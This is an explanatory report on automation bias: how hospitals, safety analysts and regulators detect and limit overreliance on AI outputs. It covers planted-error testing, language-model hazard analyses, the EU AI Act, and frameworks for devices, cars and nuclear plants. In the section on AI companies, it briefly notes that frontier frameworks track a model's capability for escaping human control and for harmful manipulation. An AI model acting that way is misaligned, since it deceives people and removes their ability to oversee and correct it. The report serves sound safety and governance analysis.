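It is less certain that such practice preserves skills. The Polish doctors did almost half of their later colonoscopies without AI, yet their unaided detection rate was lower than before. If AI caused the decline, one AI-free day a week would probably not have prevented it. The hospital should therefore use AI-free sessions mainly to measure unaided skill until it has evidence that they also prevent decline.

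Switching off the AI could also deprive patients of its help. The hospital can avoid this by running the AI in the background and showing its answer only after the radiologist has recorded a finding. For a more exact test, radiologists can read old scans with known diagnoses.

van de Sande and colleagues argue that some loss of skill isn't harmful. They call it "skill reallocation": people practise a task less because a tool does it reliably, and turn their attention to other things. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and hospital executive quoted in Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, makes a similar point. Chehade once worried that surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Within 15 or 20 years, he says, they no longer needed to, because the technology could handle many of the complications.

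This argument is reasonable for skills that the new method has made unnecessary. It doesn't apply to reading scans while the hospital counts the radiologist as a safeguard against the AI's mistakes, because the radiologist needs that skill to catch them. The hospital would also need the skill if a cyberattack disabled the AI. The hospital could decide to let the skill decline, but its assessment would then have to show that the AI is safe enough without a human check.

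### Gaming and unreported near misses

Staff who know what managers are measuring can change the result without checking the AI's output any more carefully. If the hospital sets a minimum override rate, radiologists can overrule a few harmless readings. If it sets a minimum time per scan, they can leave the scan open while they answer email. They can also warn one another about a planted case.

Even an honest effort to improve an indicator can distract people from what matters. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, warn that doctors could raise their adenoma detection rate by finding more tiny growths of uncertain importance. They point out that doctors in the Japanese study found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 in an equally large group with AI, and suggest that the AI may have drawn attention to trivial lesions. The researchers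 answer in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small and that the two groups of patients may have differed in unmeasured ways. That is a fair reply, but the hospital should still record which kinds of tumour its radiologists miss as well as how many.

People have less reason to game the test when a bad result doesn't threaten anyone's job. The hospital could tell each radiologist their own planted-error results in private and give managers only the group's figures. This need not weaken individual responsibility. Stein cites experiments in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer omission and commission errors, while merely having to follow a procedure did not have the same effect.

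Near misses are likely to be underreported. A radiologist who notices that the AI has wrongly marked a scan as clear will usually correct the report and open the next scan. Nobody has been hurt and dozens more scans are waiting, so they have little reason to fill in an incident form. A drop in reported near misses could therefore mean that the AI is making fewer errors, that radiologists are catching fewer, or that they are too busy to report them. The software could automatically save every disagreement between the radiologist and the AI, and let the radiologist give a reason with one click. That would record the errors radiologists caught, but the hospital would still need to plant errors to estimate how many they missed.

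### Setting limits that trigger a reassessment

The assessment should state which results would show that its assumptions no longer hold. The hospital can start from the number of errors it is prepared to tolerate:

highest tolerable acceptance rate = tolerable errors ÷ wrong AI readings

Suppose a hospital can tolerate 16 errors in every 1,000 scans from staff accepting wrong AI readings. The first model produces 40 wrong readings per 1,000 scans, so staff can accept at most 40% of them. They accept 25%. A better model produces only 20, which raises the limit to 80%, so staff can accept 60% of its wrong readings and still be within the limit. If a new scanner raised the first model's wrong readings to 120, its limit would fall to about 13%, and the 25% acceptance rate would be too high. The hospital therefore has to recalculate the limit whenever the AI's error rate changes.

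It also needs a warning level below the limit, because each quarter's result varies by chance. With 130 planted errors and a true acceptance rate of 25%, the radiologists would accept about 32 on average. If the hospital investigates whenever they accept 43 or more, it will have a false alarm in about 2% of quarters. If the true rate has risen to 40%, it will detect the rise within one quarter about 96% of the time. These figures assume that planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones and that one test doesn't affect the next.

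Some events should trigger a review before any figures change:

- The maker updates the model.
- The hospital buys a new scanner or starts using the AI for a new group of patients.
- Managers raise reporting targets or leave posts unfilled.
- Radiologists start using the AI in a way that the original assessment didn't cover, such as sorting the queue.

Once the hospital has crossed a limit, it can add a blind second review for the riskiest scans while it compares its measurements to narrow down the cause. If radiologists accept more planted errors but read as well as before without the AI, they still have the skill but have stopped using it, and the hospital should look at workload and at how the screen presents the AI's answer. If their unaided reading has also got worse, they need practice, and more time per scan will not be enough.

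## What happens when safety analysts rely on AI themselves?

Safety analysts now use language models to draft FMEA tables, STPA scenarios and other hazard analyses, so overreliance can affect the assessments meant to identify it. Suppose the hospital's analyst asks a language model for an STPA of the scan reader. The draft covers misread scans, software failures and late reports, but not radiologists who use the AI to sort the queue and then barely look at the scans it marked "clear". The analyst corrects some wording and approves it. Like a radiologist who misses a tumour, the analyst has made an omission error, but this one can harm more than one patient because it may leave all of them without a control for the hazard.

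### How good are the drafts?

In an early test, Diemert and Weber (2023, *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*) asked ChatGPT 78 questions about unsafe control actions in a water heater. Of the answers, 50 (64%) contained some correct and useful text, and 46 (59%) contained something incorrect. Quality fell as they added valves and a heat exchanger to the design. For the simplest heater, 5 of 6 answers contained something useful, compared with 25 of 44 for the most complex.

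That version of ChatGPT is long obsolete, but later tests also found many errors. Siddique's *The Competence Shadow* (2026) cites a study in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 generated for an STPA. It also reports that in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026), only 19% to 37% of the scenarios from four leading models were valid. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) found weaknesses in the STPAs that ChatGPT and Gemini produced on their own.

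Models have particular trouble rating risks. *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?* (Collier, Gruss and Abrahams, 2025) tested them on six consumer products. In Siddique's summary, the models were adequate at imagining hazards but poor at numerical risk assessment.

In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide more detailed evidence from the car industry. They gave nine models 1,000 test cases in which a car produces drive force when it shouldn't. The models had to describe each hazard and then rate how often the situation arises, how severe the harm would be and how easily someone could avoid it. A standard table converts these three ratings into a safety level, which determines how strict the design requirements are.

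The best model scored only 0.261 out of 1 when rating the safety level, on a measure that gives rare and common levels equal weight. A few simple rules, based on facts such as the difference in speed between two vehicles, beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and instructions. Asking the models to write out their reasoning increased the share of cases they wrongly rated as needing no safety level from 14.9% to 41.0%.

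Wu and colleagues call the models' hazard texts plausible. Most scored above 0.9 out of 1 for identifying who was at risk, but none scored above 0.2 for matching the experts' account of how the accident would unfold. In one example, the model left out a downhill slope and a 33-metre gap to the car ahead. The published scenario mentions the gap but not the slope, so the models may have lost some marks for details they were not given. The benchmark also covers only one malfunction, and newer models may do better.

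### Mistakes that look like competent work

In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) asked Claude Opus 4.1 to invent a nuclear accident and analyse it with IDHEAS-ECA. Two experts in the method reviewed the result. The analysis contained detailed knowledge of nuclear plants and realistic procedures, but it skipped the timeline and task analysis that the method requires. It also named the "dominant" failure modes without calculating any probabilities, and wrongly listed "teamwork" as one of the method's five functions. An analyst who didn't know IDHEAS-ECA well could easily have accepted the analysis despite these errors.

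Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* that analysts rarely examine the AI tool that drafts their analysis. Such a tool may cite a safety standard that doesn't exist, or keep no record of which prompt produced which result. The researchers ran an STPA on this type of tool and built the resulting rules into their own tool. For every action of every controller, their software makes the model fill in all four types of unsafe control action or explain why one doesn't apply, so the model can't simply skip a type. But the model also draws up the control structure. If it leaves out the managers who set a hospital's reporting targets, for example, the table of unsafe control actions will look complete even though the managers' actions are missing.

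A mistake can also spread after someone has accepted it. *The Amplifier Effect* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) describes two European compliance platforms that copy a user's answer and its evidence to related questions in other sets of rules. An AI assistant can suggest which questions are related. With four sets of rules and an average of three related questions in each of the other three, one answer supports 1 + 3 × 3 = 10 claims. If the evidence is a security scan that covered only one of a product's three parts, all ten claims have the same gap. The paper analyses the platforms' design and has no data on how often users make such mistakes.

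### The competence shadow

An AI draft with no wrong entries can still make an analysis worse if it stops the analyst from thinking of other hazards. Siddique calls this the competence shadow. He divides an analyst's competence into five parts: knowledge of the system, knowledge of safety standards, experience of how systems fail in use, understanding of the setting, and judgement. Siddique argues that language models are strong on standards and documents but weak on experience, setting and judgement, so their drafts will tend to steer analysts away from hazards that require those to recognise.

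Four effects reduce the analyst's ability to find what the draft left out. Each value is the share of that ability that remains.

| Effect | How it works | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | The draft's categories limit which hazards the analyst thinks of | 0.8 |
| Attention | Checking the draft leaves less effort for finding what is missing | 0.3 |
| Self-doubt | The analyst drops findings that the AI did not list | 0.7 |
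| Time pressure | Managers cut the schedule because the draft took only minutes | 0.6 |

Siddique compares four ways of dividing the work. In the formulas, *h* is the share of hazards the analyst finds alone and *a* is the share the AI finds alone. *s* is the product of the first three effects, and *t* is the effect of time pressure.

| Way of working | Share of hazards found |
|---|---|
| **AI first:** one analyst reviews the AI's draft | *a* + (1 − *a*) × *s* × *t* × *h* |
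| **Separate:** *k* analysts and the AI work independently, and someone merges the lists | 1 − *c* × *b* − (1 − *c*) × (1 − *h*)ᵏ × (1 − *a*) |
| **AI as clerk:** the analyst does the analysis and the AI handles formatting and cross-references | *h* × (1 − *e* × *d*) |
| **Analyst first:** the analyst writes a list and the AI looks for gaps | *h* + (1 − *h*) × *y* × (1 − *v*) × *a* |

When the participants work separately, *c* is the correlation between them and *b* is the chance that they share a blind spot. When the AI acts as a clerk, *e* is the chance that a task with safety content reaches it by mistake, and *d* is the share of hazards this affects. When the analyst goes first, *y* is the share of the AI's additions that the analyst accepts, and *v* is how much the analyst's list narrows the AI's search.

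Suppose the scan reader has 100 hazards. The analyst would find 85 alone and the AI's draft contains 65, so 35 are missing from the draft. An analyst whom the draft didn't affect would find 85% of those, or about 30, and the final analysis would contain about 95. The four effects reduce this step by step:

| After adding | Hazards found outside the draft | Total found |
|---|---|---|
| No effects | 29.8 | 94.8 |
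| Framing | 23.8 | 88.8 |
| Attention | 7.1 | 72.1 |
| Self-doubt | 5.0 | 70.0 |
| Time pressure | 3.0 | 68.0 |

The analyst and the AI together find 68 hazards, 17 fewer than the analyst would find alone. With Siddique's other illustrative values, they find 88 if they work separately, 84 if the analyst uses the AI as a clerk, and 90 if the analyst goes first.

### What the model derives and what it assumes

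The formulas follow from the model's assumptions, but nobody has measured the values in them. Siddique calls the values illustrative and says the qualitative conclusions hold for a wide range of them.

The formula for AI-first work also gives the lowest *a* at which the analysis is no worse than the analyst's own:

*a* ≥ *h* × (1 − *s* × *t*) ÷ (1 − *s* × *t* × *h*)

Siddique reports 0.74, but the formula gives 0.84. The AI would therefore have to find 84 of the 100 hazards by itself, almost as many as the analyst.

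The comparison between ways of working is less fair than it looks because the figure of 88 for separate work uses three analysts, while AI-first work uses one. By the same formula, three analysts without any AI would find 87.8 hazards, so the AI adds almost nothing. With one analyst and the AI, the formula gives 84, fewer than the 85 the analyst finds alone. This can't be right, because adding a second list doesn't remove hazards from the first. The formula subtracts 12 hazards for shared blind spots, but the analyst's 85 doesn't include that deduction.

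The figure of 90 for letting the analyst go first assumes that the analyst has the full time available, although Siddique's own definition says time pressure applies here too. Equal amounts of time give a different picture:

| Time available | AI first | Analyst first |
|---|---|---|
| Full time | 70 | 90 |
| 15% less | 69 | 81 |
| 40% less | 68 | 67 |

On these numbers, asking analysts to start without AI gains nothing if managers also cut their time by 40%.

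The attention value worsens the result most in the worked case, and it is also hard to defend. Siddique assumes that an analyst who spends 30% of their effort looking for new hazards keeps 30% of their ability to find them. But people often find the obvious hazards early, so the first 30% of the effort could produce well over 30% of the findings. Siddique also assumes, in the AI's favour, that the analyst keeps every correct entry in the draft and that the hazards the AI missed are no harder to find than the rest.

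### Slow review has its own risks

Stein looks at people who review safety evidence, such as staff at a nuclear regulator who use AI to summarise applications or check them against the rules. A technical review can take months, so reviewers have time to go back to the evidence, whereas pilots may have seconds to respond to wrong advice. Several people usually examine the same application, and they have to justify their conclusions in writing, so others can challenge their reasoning.

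These protections can weaken without anyone noticing. Like the radiologists, reviewers may check a reliable tool less over time. Long documents make it tempting to accept the AI's summary, and each reviewer may assume that a colleague has checked it. Suppose the AI's summary of a 3,000-page application leaves out a failed pump test. One reviewer writes a memo based on the summary, another checks the memo's reasoning, and a manager approves it, all without opening the test report.

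Stein's question, "will anyone catch it?", therefore applies to the whole review. Answering it means finding out who has the skill and authority to spot the AI's errors, and whether they are really looking. Stein recommends five kinds of control:

| Control | In the pump example |
|---|---|
| First judgement without AI | A reviewer reads the pump documents and records a view before seeing the summary |
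| Prominent uncertainty and limits | The summary lists the documents the AI could not read |
| Links to evidence | Each statement about the pump leads to its source |
| Regular manual reviews | Staff still know which pump tests an application should contain |
| Personal responsibility and monitoring | One named person answers for the pump finding, and managers test whether reviewers catch planted errors |

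Links work better against wrong statements than against omissions, because an omitted finding has no link to follow. Forming a judgement first protects against both, but it takes time, so Stein would require it only for the findings that matter most to safety. The regulator would have to choose those findings from the application itself, because choosing from the AI's summary would exclude the pump test.

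Stein acknowledges that nuclear regulators still make little use of AI in their reviews, so there is almost no direct evidence of how it affects them. The argument relies on evidence from medicine, aviation and the Patriot incidents. The controls are sensible precautions, but Stein has no trial showing that they work in regulatory review.

### Can AI add more hazards than it hides?

An AI's draft can narrow an analyst's attention and still improve the analysis. In the worked case, the analyst alone misses 15 hazards, and the draft contains about 10 of them. The draft therefore helps overall if it causes the analyst to overlook fewer than 10 of the 30 hazards outside it that they would have found unaided. This means the analyst has to keep more than about 67% of their unaided ability to find what the AI missed. With Siddique's values, they keep only 10%, but the true figure could be above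 or below 67%.

Language models can add hazards to an analysis, as they did when they suggested 79 new failure modes for the radiotherapy planning tool. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) compared teams with and without AI in ten workshops with 54 participants. The teams considered a companion chatbot and an AI that allocates donor kidneys.

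| Risks listed | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot | 96 | 80 |
| Kidney allocation | 46 | 42 |

Teams with AI listed 20% more risks for the chatbot and 10% more for kidney allocation than teams without it. Govers and colleagues report increases of 48% and 22% in "impacts", but the 48% for the chatbot includes benefits and mitigations, and the 22% for kidney allocation matches the increase in benefits alone. Raters judged the chatbot risks from teams with AI to be more plausible and more severe, but found no such difference for kidney allocation, which requires more specialist knowledge.

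A longer list may still leave out the most important risks. The AI mostly suggested problems with what a model can do, while people thought of more systemic and long-term risks. In the hospital, an AI might list many ways to misread a scan but miss the effect of not replacing two radiologists who retire. The workshops also didn't test work that starts with the AI's ideas. Teams could choose when to use the AI, and mostly turned to it when they ran out of ideas or time. Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from it. One participant said that under time pressure the team became "less critical of what the tool said".

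Other research supports the concern about narrowing. In *Privy* (2025), some people who used AI to assess privacy risks accepted its suggestions unchanged, and some worried that it was biasing their thinking. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) reports that people's ideas became less diverse when a model led the work or offered suggestions. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), AI's ideas for new products were seven times more likely to rank in the top tenth but were also more alike, though newer models generally produced more varied ideas. A lack of variety matters more in hazard analysis than in product development, because a company can do well with one excellent idea, while an analyst has to find every serious hazard.

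### A comparison that could settle it

Siddique calls for controlled studies of safety engineers under each way of working. Researchers could randomly assign analysts to work alone, review an AI draft, or write their own list before seeing the AI's. The system being assessed should have a long incident record that neither the analysts nor the model has seen, so that the list of real hazards doesn't depend only on expert opinion. Judges who didn't know how each analyst had worked would count the hazards and rate their severity.

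The most useful figure would be how many of the hazards missing from the AI's draft each group finds. Suppose the draft misses 20 hazards, and analysts working alone find 17 of them on average. If analysts who start from the draft find 12, they have kept 71% of their ability to find these hazards, and with the other numbers in the worked case the draft helps slightly. If they find only 8, they have kept 47%, and the draft does more harm than good. The researchers should also count severe hazards separately, because finding ten extra minor hazards wouldn't make up for missing one that could kill a patient.

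They would need to run the comparison twice, once with the usual amount of time and once with less, because a hospital that buys an AI to speed up its safety assessments is unlikely to still give its analysts 40 hours.

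## What do laws, standards and company frameworks require?

The European Union names automation bias in its AI Act, and rules for medical devices, cars and nuclear plants cover parts of the problem under other names. None of them limits the share of wrong AI outputs that people may accept, though a hospital can measure this share for its radiologists.

### Risk management under the EU AI Act

The AI Act sets some of its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems, such as AI for hiring and AI in many regulated products. Most of these duties fall on the provider, usually the company that makes the system. Others fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses it, which for the scan reader is the hospital. Under draft guidelines from the European Commission, summarised in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, human involvement has no effect on whether a system counts as high-risk, so the provider can't avoid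 its duties by pointing out that a radiologist has the final word.

Article 9 requires the maker to manage risks throughout the system's life. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the maker has to:

1. identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks when people use the system as intended;
2. estimate and evaluate the risks of intended use and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse";
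3. evaluate other risks that appear in data collected after launch;
4. adopt measures to address the risks from step 1.

Overreliance can occur in both intended use and foreseeable misuse. A radiologist who follows the manual and accepts a wrong "clear" result is using the scan reader as intended. One who lets the AI sort the queue and barely looks at the "clear" scans may be misusing it in a foreseeable way. *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, adds that misuse can be unintentional, so this could count as misuse even if the radiologist didn't realise it.

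Step 4 mentions only the risks of intended use, so a maker might argue that it has to evaluate the queue-sorting but not prevent it. That argument would probably fail, because Recital 65, in the Act's explanatory introduction, also calls for measures against foreseeable misuse.

A more serious gap is that Article 9 covers only risks that the maker can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. If the hospital doesn't replace two radiologists who retire, the remaining staff may check less, but the maker can do little about that. The draft standard also lets the maker decide how much risk is acceptable. It requires objective criteria but sets no levels, so one maker could tolerate 5 missed errors per 1,000 scans and another 16.

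### Is it enough to make people aware of the bias?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The maker must also enable them "to remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the Act calls automation bias.

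In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe this is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias. They see a considerable risk that makers will treat it as only a duty to warn users. The scan reader's maker, for example, might add "Users may rely too much on the AI's output" to the manual and do nothing more.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this would not be enough. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so they think the maker has to use measures that make the bias less likely and check that they work. This is a sensible reading, because a warning that changes nothing hardly makes oversight effective. But a maker could reply that the legislators chose to require awareness of overreliance rather than a reduction in it. The article also requires these measures only "as appropriate and proportionate". Courts have not yet settled the question.

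The evidence favours the stricter reading. The Pakistani physicians were still swayed by flawed advice after training in critical evaluation, and pilots benefited more from practising with failed automation than from warnings about it. Awareness may help, but a maker that relies on it alone has little reason to expect users to catch errors.

Stronger warnings can also backfire, as the hospital's stern warning described in the first section did. Laux and Ruschemeier note that Article 14 mentions overreliance but not underreliance, so makers have a reason to encourage people to overrule the AI too often. The deployer and the people affected by the decisions would bear the consequences.

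The Act also divides responsibility in a way that doesn't match the causes of overreliance:

| Cause | Who mainly controls it |
|---|---|
| How the screen presents the AI's answer | Maker |
| What the instructions explain about errors | Maker |
| Number of scans per shift | Hospital |
| Training and choice of staff | Hospital |
| Penalties for slow work | Hospital |

Article 14 mentions automation bias only in the maker's duties. Article 26 requires the hospital to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but doesn't mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think the hospital should still have to act on the causes of the bias that it controls. This is plausible, but the law doesn't explicitly state such a duty.

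The Act also originally required organisations to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) replaces this with a weaker duty to take measures that support staff in learning about AI.

US states including Maryland and Texas are taking a similar approach to government use of AI by introducing human review and impact assessments. Spatola, who describes these measures, warns that lawmakers may "confuse human presence with human judgment". Spatola recommends testing whether officials can still spot the AI's failures after repeated use, which would be much more useful than requiring a reviewer's signature.

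### Proving that someone overrelied

If a radiologist signs off on an AI's wrong "clear" result and the patient later dies of cancer, a regulator would struggle to prove that automation bias caused the mistake, even if the Act requires effective measures. The radiologist might have missed the tumour without the AI, just as many physicians in the CORA study were already wrong before they saw the AI's wrong answers.

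Laux and Ruschemeier explain that one decision is rarely enough to establish a bias, and that re-enacting the work as an experiment would probably cost too much. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the AI system's maker told users and how long each decision took. If a log showed that a radiologist spent four seconds on each scan, it would count more against the radiologist than against the maker, because the hospital may have set the pace.

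Some decisions have no agreed right answer, which can make it impossible to show that a recommendation was wrong and that accepting it was therefore overreliance. Suppose the maker of a recruitment tool considers a selection fair if each group's success rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. The tool recommends interviews for 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men, a ratio of 75%. This fails the maker's test, but a manager might still consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't bind the manager to the maker's threshold.

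The Act requires a specific check for one use, identifying people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where the law considers this disproportionate. The check provides less protection than it seems if both people start from the AI's match (see the section on dependence).

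### Late standards and later deadlines

Detailed standards could fill many of these gaps. A maker that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has officially recognised, is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. But the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing.

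The draft on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026, in the edition from Germany's standards body, DIN), lists clauses titled "Awareness of automation bias" and "Testing for automation bias" in its contents. This looks promising, because a duty to test would go well beyond a warning in the manual. However, the two clauses together take up less than a page, which leaves little room to specify how many people to test, which errors to plant or how often to plant them. The draft also has a clause on keeping reviewers of biometric matches independent.

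The public could comment on the draft until 7 October 2026, according to DIN. Those comments may not change the first edition, because CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted a faster procedure for delayed AI standards that lets them skip the final vote after a positive consultation and deal with comments in the next version. If they use it here, a weak testing clause could take effect even if experts object to it. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for a more open process.

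The delays have also postponed the law's duties for listed uses such as hiring until 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028.

By then, the scan reader may no longer be covered. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to another part of the Act's list of products, as LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports. Articles 9 and 14 do not apply directly to products in that part, according to the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If the proposal becomes law, medical device rules will have to address overreliance instead.

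These duties may not apply to the hospital's general-purpose assistant, because classification depends on what the provider intends the system for. If the provider sells the assistant for office work, it may not count as high-risk, even though nurses ask it about drug doses.

### Medical devices

Medical device makers generally follow IEC 62366-1, an international standard on usability engineering. The maker describes the users and where they work, identifies situations in which a use error could cause harm, and improves the design through early tests. It then runs a final test with representative users in selected situations. FDA's human factors guidance takes a similar approach, using the critical tasks from the use-related risk analysis described earlier.

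In both cases, the maker tests what its analysis identified as risky, so if the analysis left out wrong readings, users may never see one during testing. The standard also excludes "abnormal use", which means deliberate use that the maker could not reasonably control through the interface. A maker might class queue-sorting as abnormal use, even though a screen that lists all the "clear" scans together encourages it.

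Even a test that includes wrong AI readings may be too small to give a useful estimate of how often users accept them. FDA's 2016 guidance recommended at least 15 participants from each group of users. If 15 radiologists each see one wrong "clear" reading and none of them accept it, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as 18%. A test of that size can reveal a confusing screen, which is its main purpose, but it can't show that radiologists catch nearly all errors.

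Makers of AI for medical images often already have better data. In a reader study, doctors interpret the same scans with and without the AI, and the scans naturally include some that the AI misreads. If 10 radiologists read 200 scans and the AI misreads 8 of them, the study contains 80 decisions made with a wrong AI reading, equivalent to about 26 independent trials with the correlation assumed earlier. An average accuracy score doesn't show how the doctors did on those decisions. Regulators could ask makers to report these results separately, which would take almost no extra work.

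### Driving

Car regulation has gone furthest in making overreliance something inspectors can test. Carmakers use ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that occur even though nothing has broken, as in the 2016 Tesla crash. It also covers foreseeable misuse, including a driver who stops watching the road and so can't correct the system's mistake.

The carmaker sorts driving situations into four groups and tries to shrink the two hazardous ones:

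| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The driver watches the road and brakes when the system misses a trailer | The driver is reading a message when the system misses a trailer |
| **Unknown** | A harmless situation that nobody has considered | A driver finds a new way to fool the attention sensor |

For a known hazard, the carmaker changes the design or shows that the remaining risk is acceptable. To find unknown hazards, it tests the car in many conditions and keeps looking after launch. This addresses a weakness in ordinary hazard lists, because the carmaker has to assume its list is incomplete. But under the standard, the carmaker chooses and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk.

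UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, is more specific. It covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible, and a carmaker in a country that applies it needs official approval. The system must monitor whether the driver is still engaged. In the 2024 text, this works roughly as follows:

1. If the driver looks away from the road for five seconds, the system asks them to look back. It gives a similar warning if they take their hands off the wheel.
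2. If they don't respond, the warnings become stronger and eventually tell them to take control.
3. If they still don't respond, the car brings itself to a stop.
4. If they repeatedly fail to pay attention, the system becomes unavailable for the rest of the drive.

An inspector can test this on a track by looking away and timing each of the system's responses. The approval authority also examines the carmaker's safety documents and tests the car on the road. The regulation forbids carmakers from misleading customers about what the system can do and requires them to monitor and report safety problems once the cars are in use.

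A comparable rule for scan-reading software would require it to detect when a radiologist has spent only four seconds on a scan, prompt them to look again, and block the sign-off if they don't. The AI Act's duty of awareness sets no requirement this specific.

The driving rule still measures only signs of attention. At 120 km/h, a car travels 167 metres in the five seconds before the first warning. A driver can also watch the road and still expect the car to brake. In the earlier Volvo experiment, people hit the object even though the researchers had explained the system's limits and reminders had kept their eyes on the road. A system could therefore pass every test of driver monitoring even if many of its drivers would fail to correct its mistakes. To detect this problem, regulators would have to test ordinary drivers on a track in a car set up not to brake.

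### Nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission addresses the problem earlier, when a company decides which jobs to automate. Its reviewers use NUREG-0711, a guide to examining how a plant's designers have accounted for human operators. Under the 2012 edition, they check that the company has listed the functions that keep the plant safe, assigned each to people, automation or both, and explained why. If software controls the cooling, for example, the company has to consider what operators would need to know and do if the software failed.

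These decisions then shape the staffing, displays, procedures and training. Before the plant opens, crews work through realistic scenarios, including failures of instruments and controls, in a simulator of the complete control room. The company also needs a plan to monitor whether performance declines once the plant is running. A hospital that followed the same steps would consider staffing before it bought the scan reader, and test its radiologists again after a year.

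The guide is not itself binding, and it was written long before AI advisers could explain a wrong diagnosis convincingly. Operators can see from a blank gauge that something has failed, but wrong advice may look the same as good advice. A company could run many equipment failures in its simulator and learn little about how often crews would accept wrong advice. The guide also sets no limit on how often crews may accept it.

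### What AI companies track

Developers of the most capable AI models publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated February 2026, tracks five capabilities: cyberattacks, helping to make weapons of mass destruction, advanced autonomy, escaping human control and harmful manipulation. Overreliance is not on the list. Harmful manipulation comes closest, but it refers to a model's ability to strategically distort people's beliefs or behaviour at scale, which does not cover a radiologist who accepts a model's unintentional error.

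OpenAI's April 2025 framework also left overreliance out of its tracked categories, which were biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. To be tracked, a risk had to be able to kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and the harm had to be sudden or impossible to remedy. Overreliance usually causes many smaller harms over a long period, which helps to explain why it was left out.

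The companies have a reasonable case for dealing with overreliance elsewhere. Microsoft argues that its wider governance programme is the right place for risks that depend heavily on how and where people use a system. It doesn't name overreliance there, but the argument applies. The same model might draft scan reports in one product and party invitations in another. How often people accept its mistakes depends on their expertise, the interface and how much time they have, so testing the model alone can't measure it. Most remedies are also part of the product, such as showing the AI's answer only after the user has recorded their own. Microsoft's framework for product teams, described earlier, covers these matters.

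But Microsoft commits to more under the frontier framework. The company rates each capability as low, medium, high or critical, repeats its initial checks at least every six months, and promises to pause development and deployment if it can't sufficiently reduce a risk. The product framework has no threshold for a high risk of overreliance, so no result would clearly stop a launch.

Some causes of overreliance also lie in the model. If a model fails to mention a file it couldn't open, every product built on it may give users an incomplete report. The developer can test for this once, before release, while the makers of each product test how their own users respond. If product teams had to do all the testing, each would have to discover the same flaw.

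### What the largest companies disclose

Most organisations that use AI don't develop frontier models, and outsiders can see little of how they manage its risks. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, examined what 200 large listed companies had published by early 2026. The sample included the 100 largest in the world and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. A language model searched 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, for statements about any of 24 AI risks, and people checked every classification.

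| Share of companies that acknowledged | Largest 100 | Largest 1,000 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one AI risk | 68% | 38% |
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | 11.6% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 6% | 1.5% |

The 1.5% estimate is imprecise, but even the upper end of its 95% interval (0.6% to 5.5%) is low. The weighting implies that the estimate is based on six companies in the top 100 and one in the random sample, with that one company counted nine times.

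Companies with more at stake did only slightly better. Among the largest 100 companies, 13% of those in sectors that experts considered extremely vulnerable to overreliance acknowledged the risk. Experts in the team's earlier Delphi study also rated organisations that deploy AI as highly responsible for addressing it (4.1 out of 5 on average), but only 6% of the deployers in the top 100 mentioned it.

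These figures measure what companies disclose, and a company may manage a risk well without publishing anything about it. The researchers invited 178 companies to make corrections, but only 16 replied. The sample also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, because it includes only companies that were publicly listed in December 2025. The category covers emotional dependence as well as accepting wrong output, so the six companies that acknowledged it may have meant only emotional dependence.

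Saeri and colleagues found that 71 of the 100 largest companies described at least one measure against AI risks, but rarely explained which risk it was for. They recommend that companies report each measure together with the risk it addresses. For overreliance, this would mean that a company promising human review of its AI's decisions also states which errors it expects the reviewers to catch.
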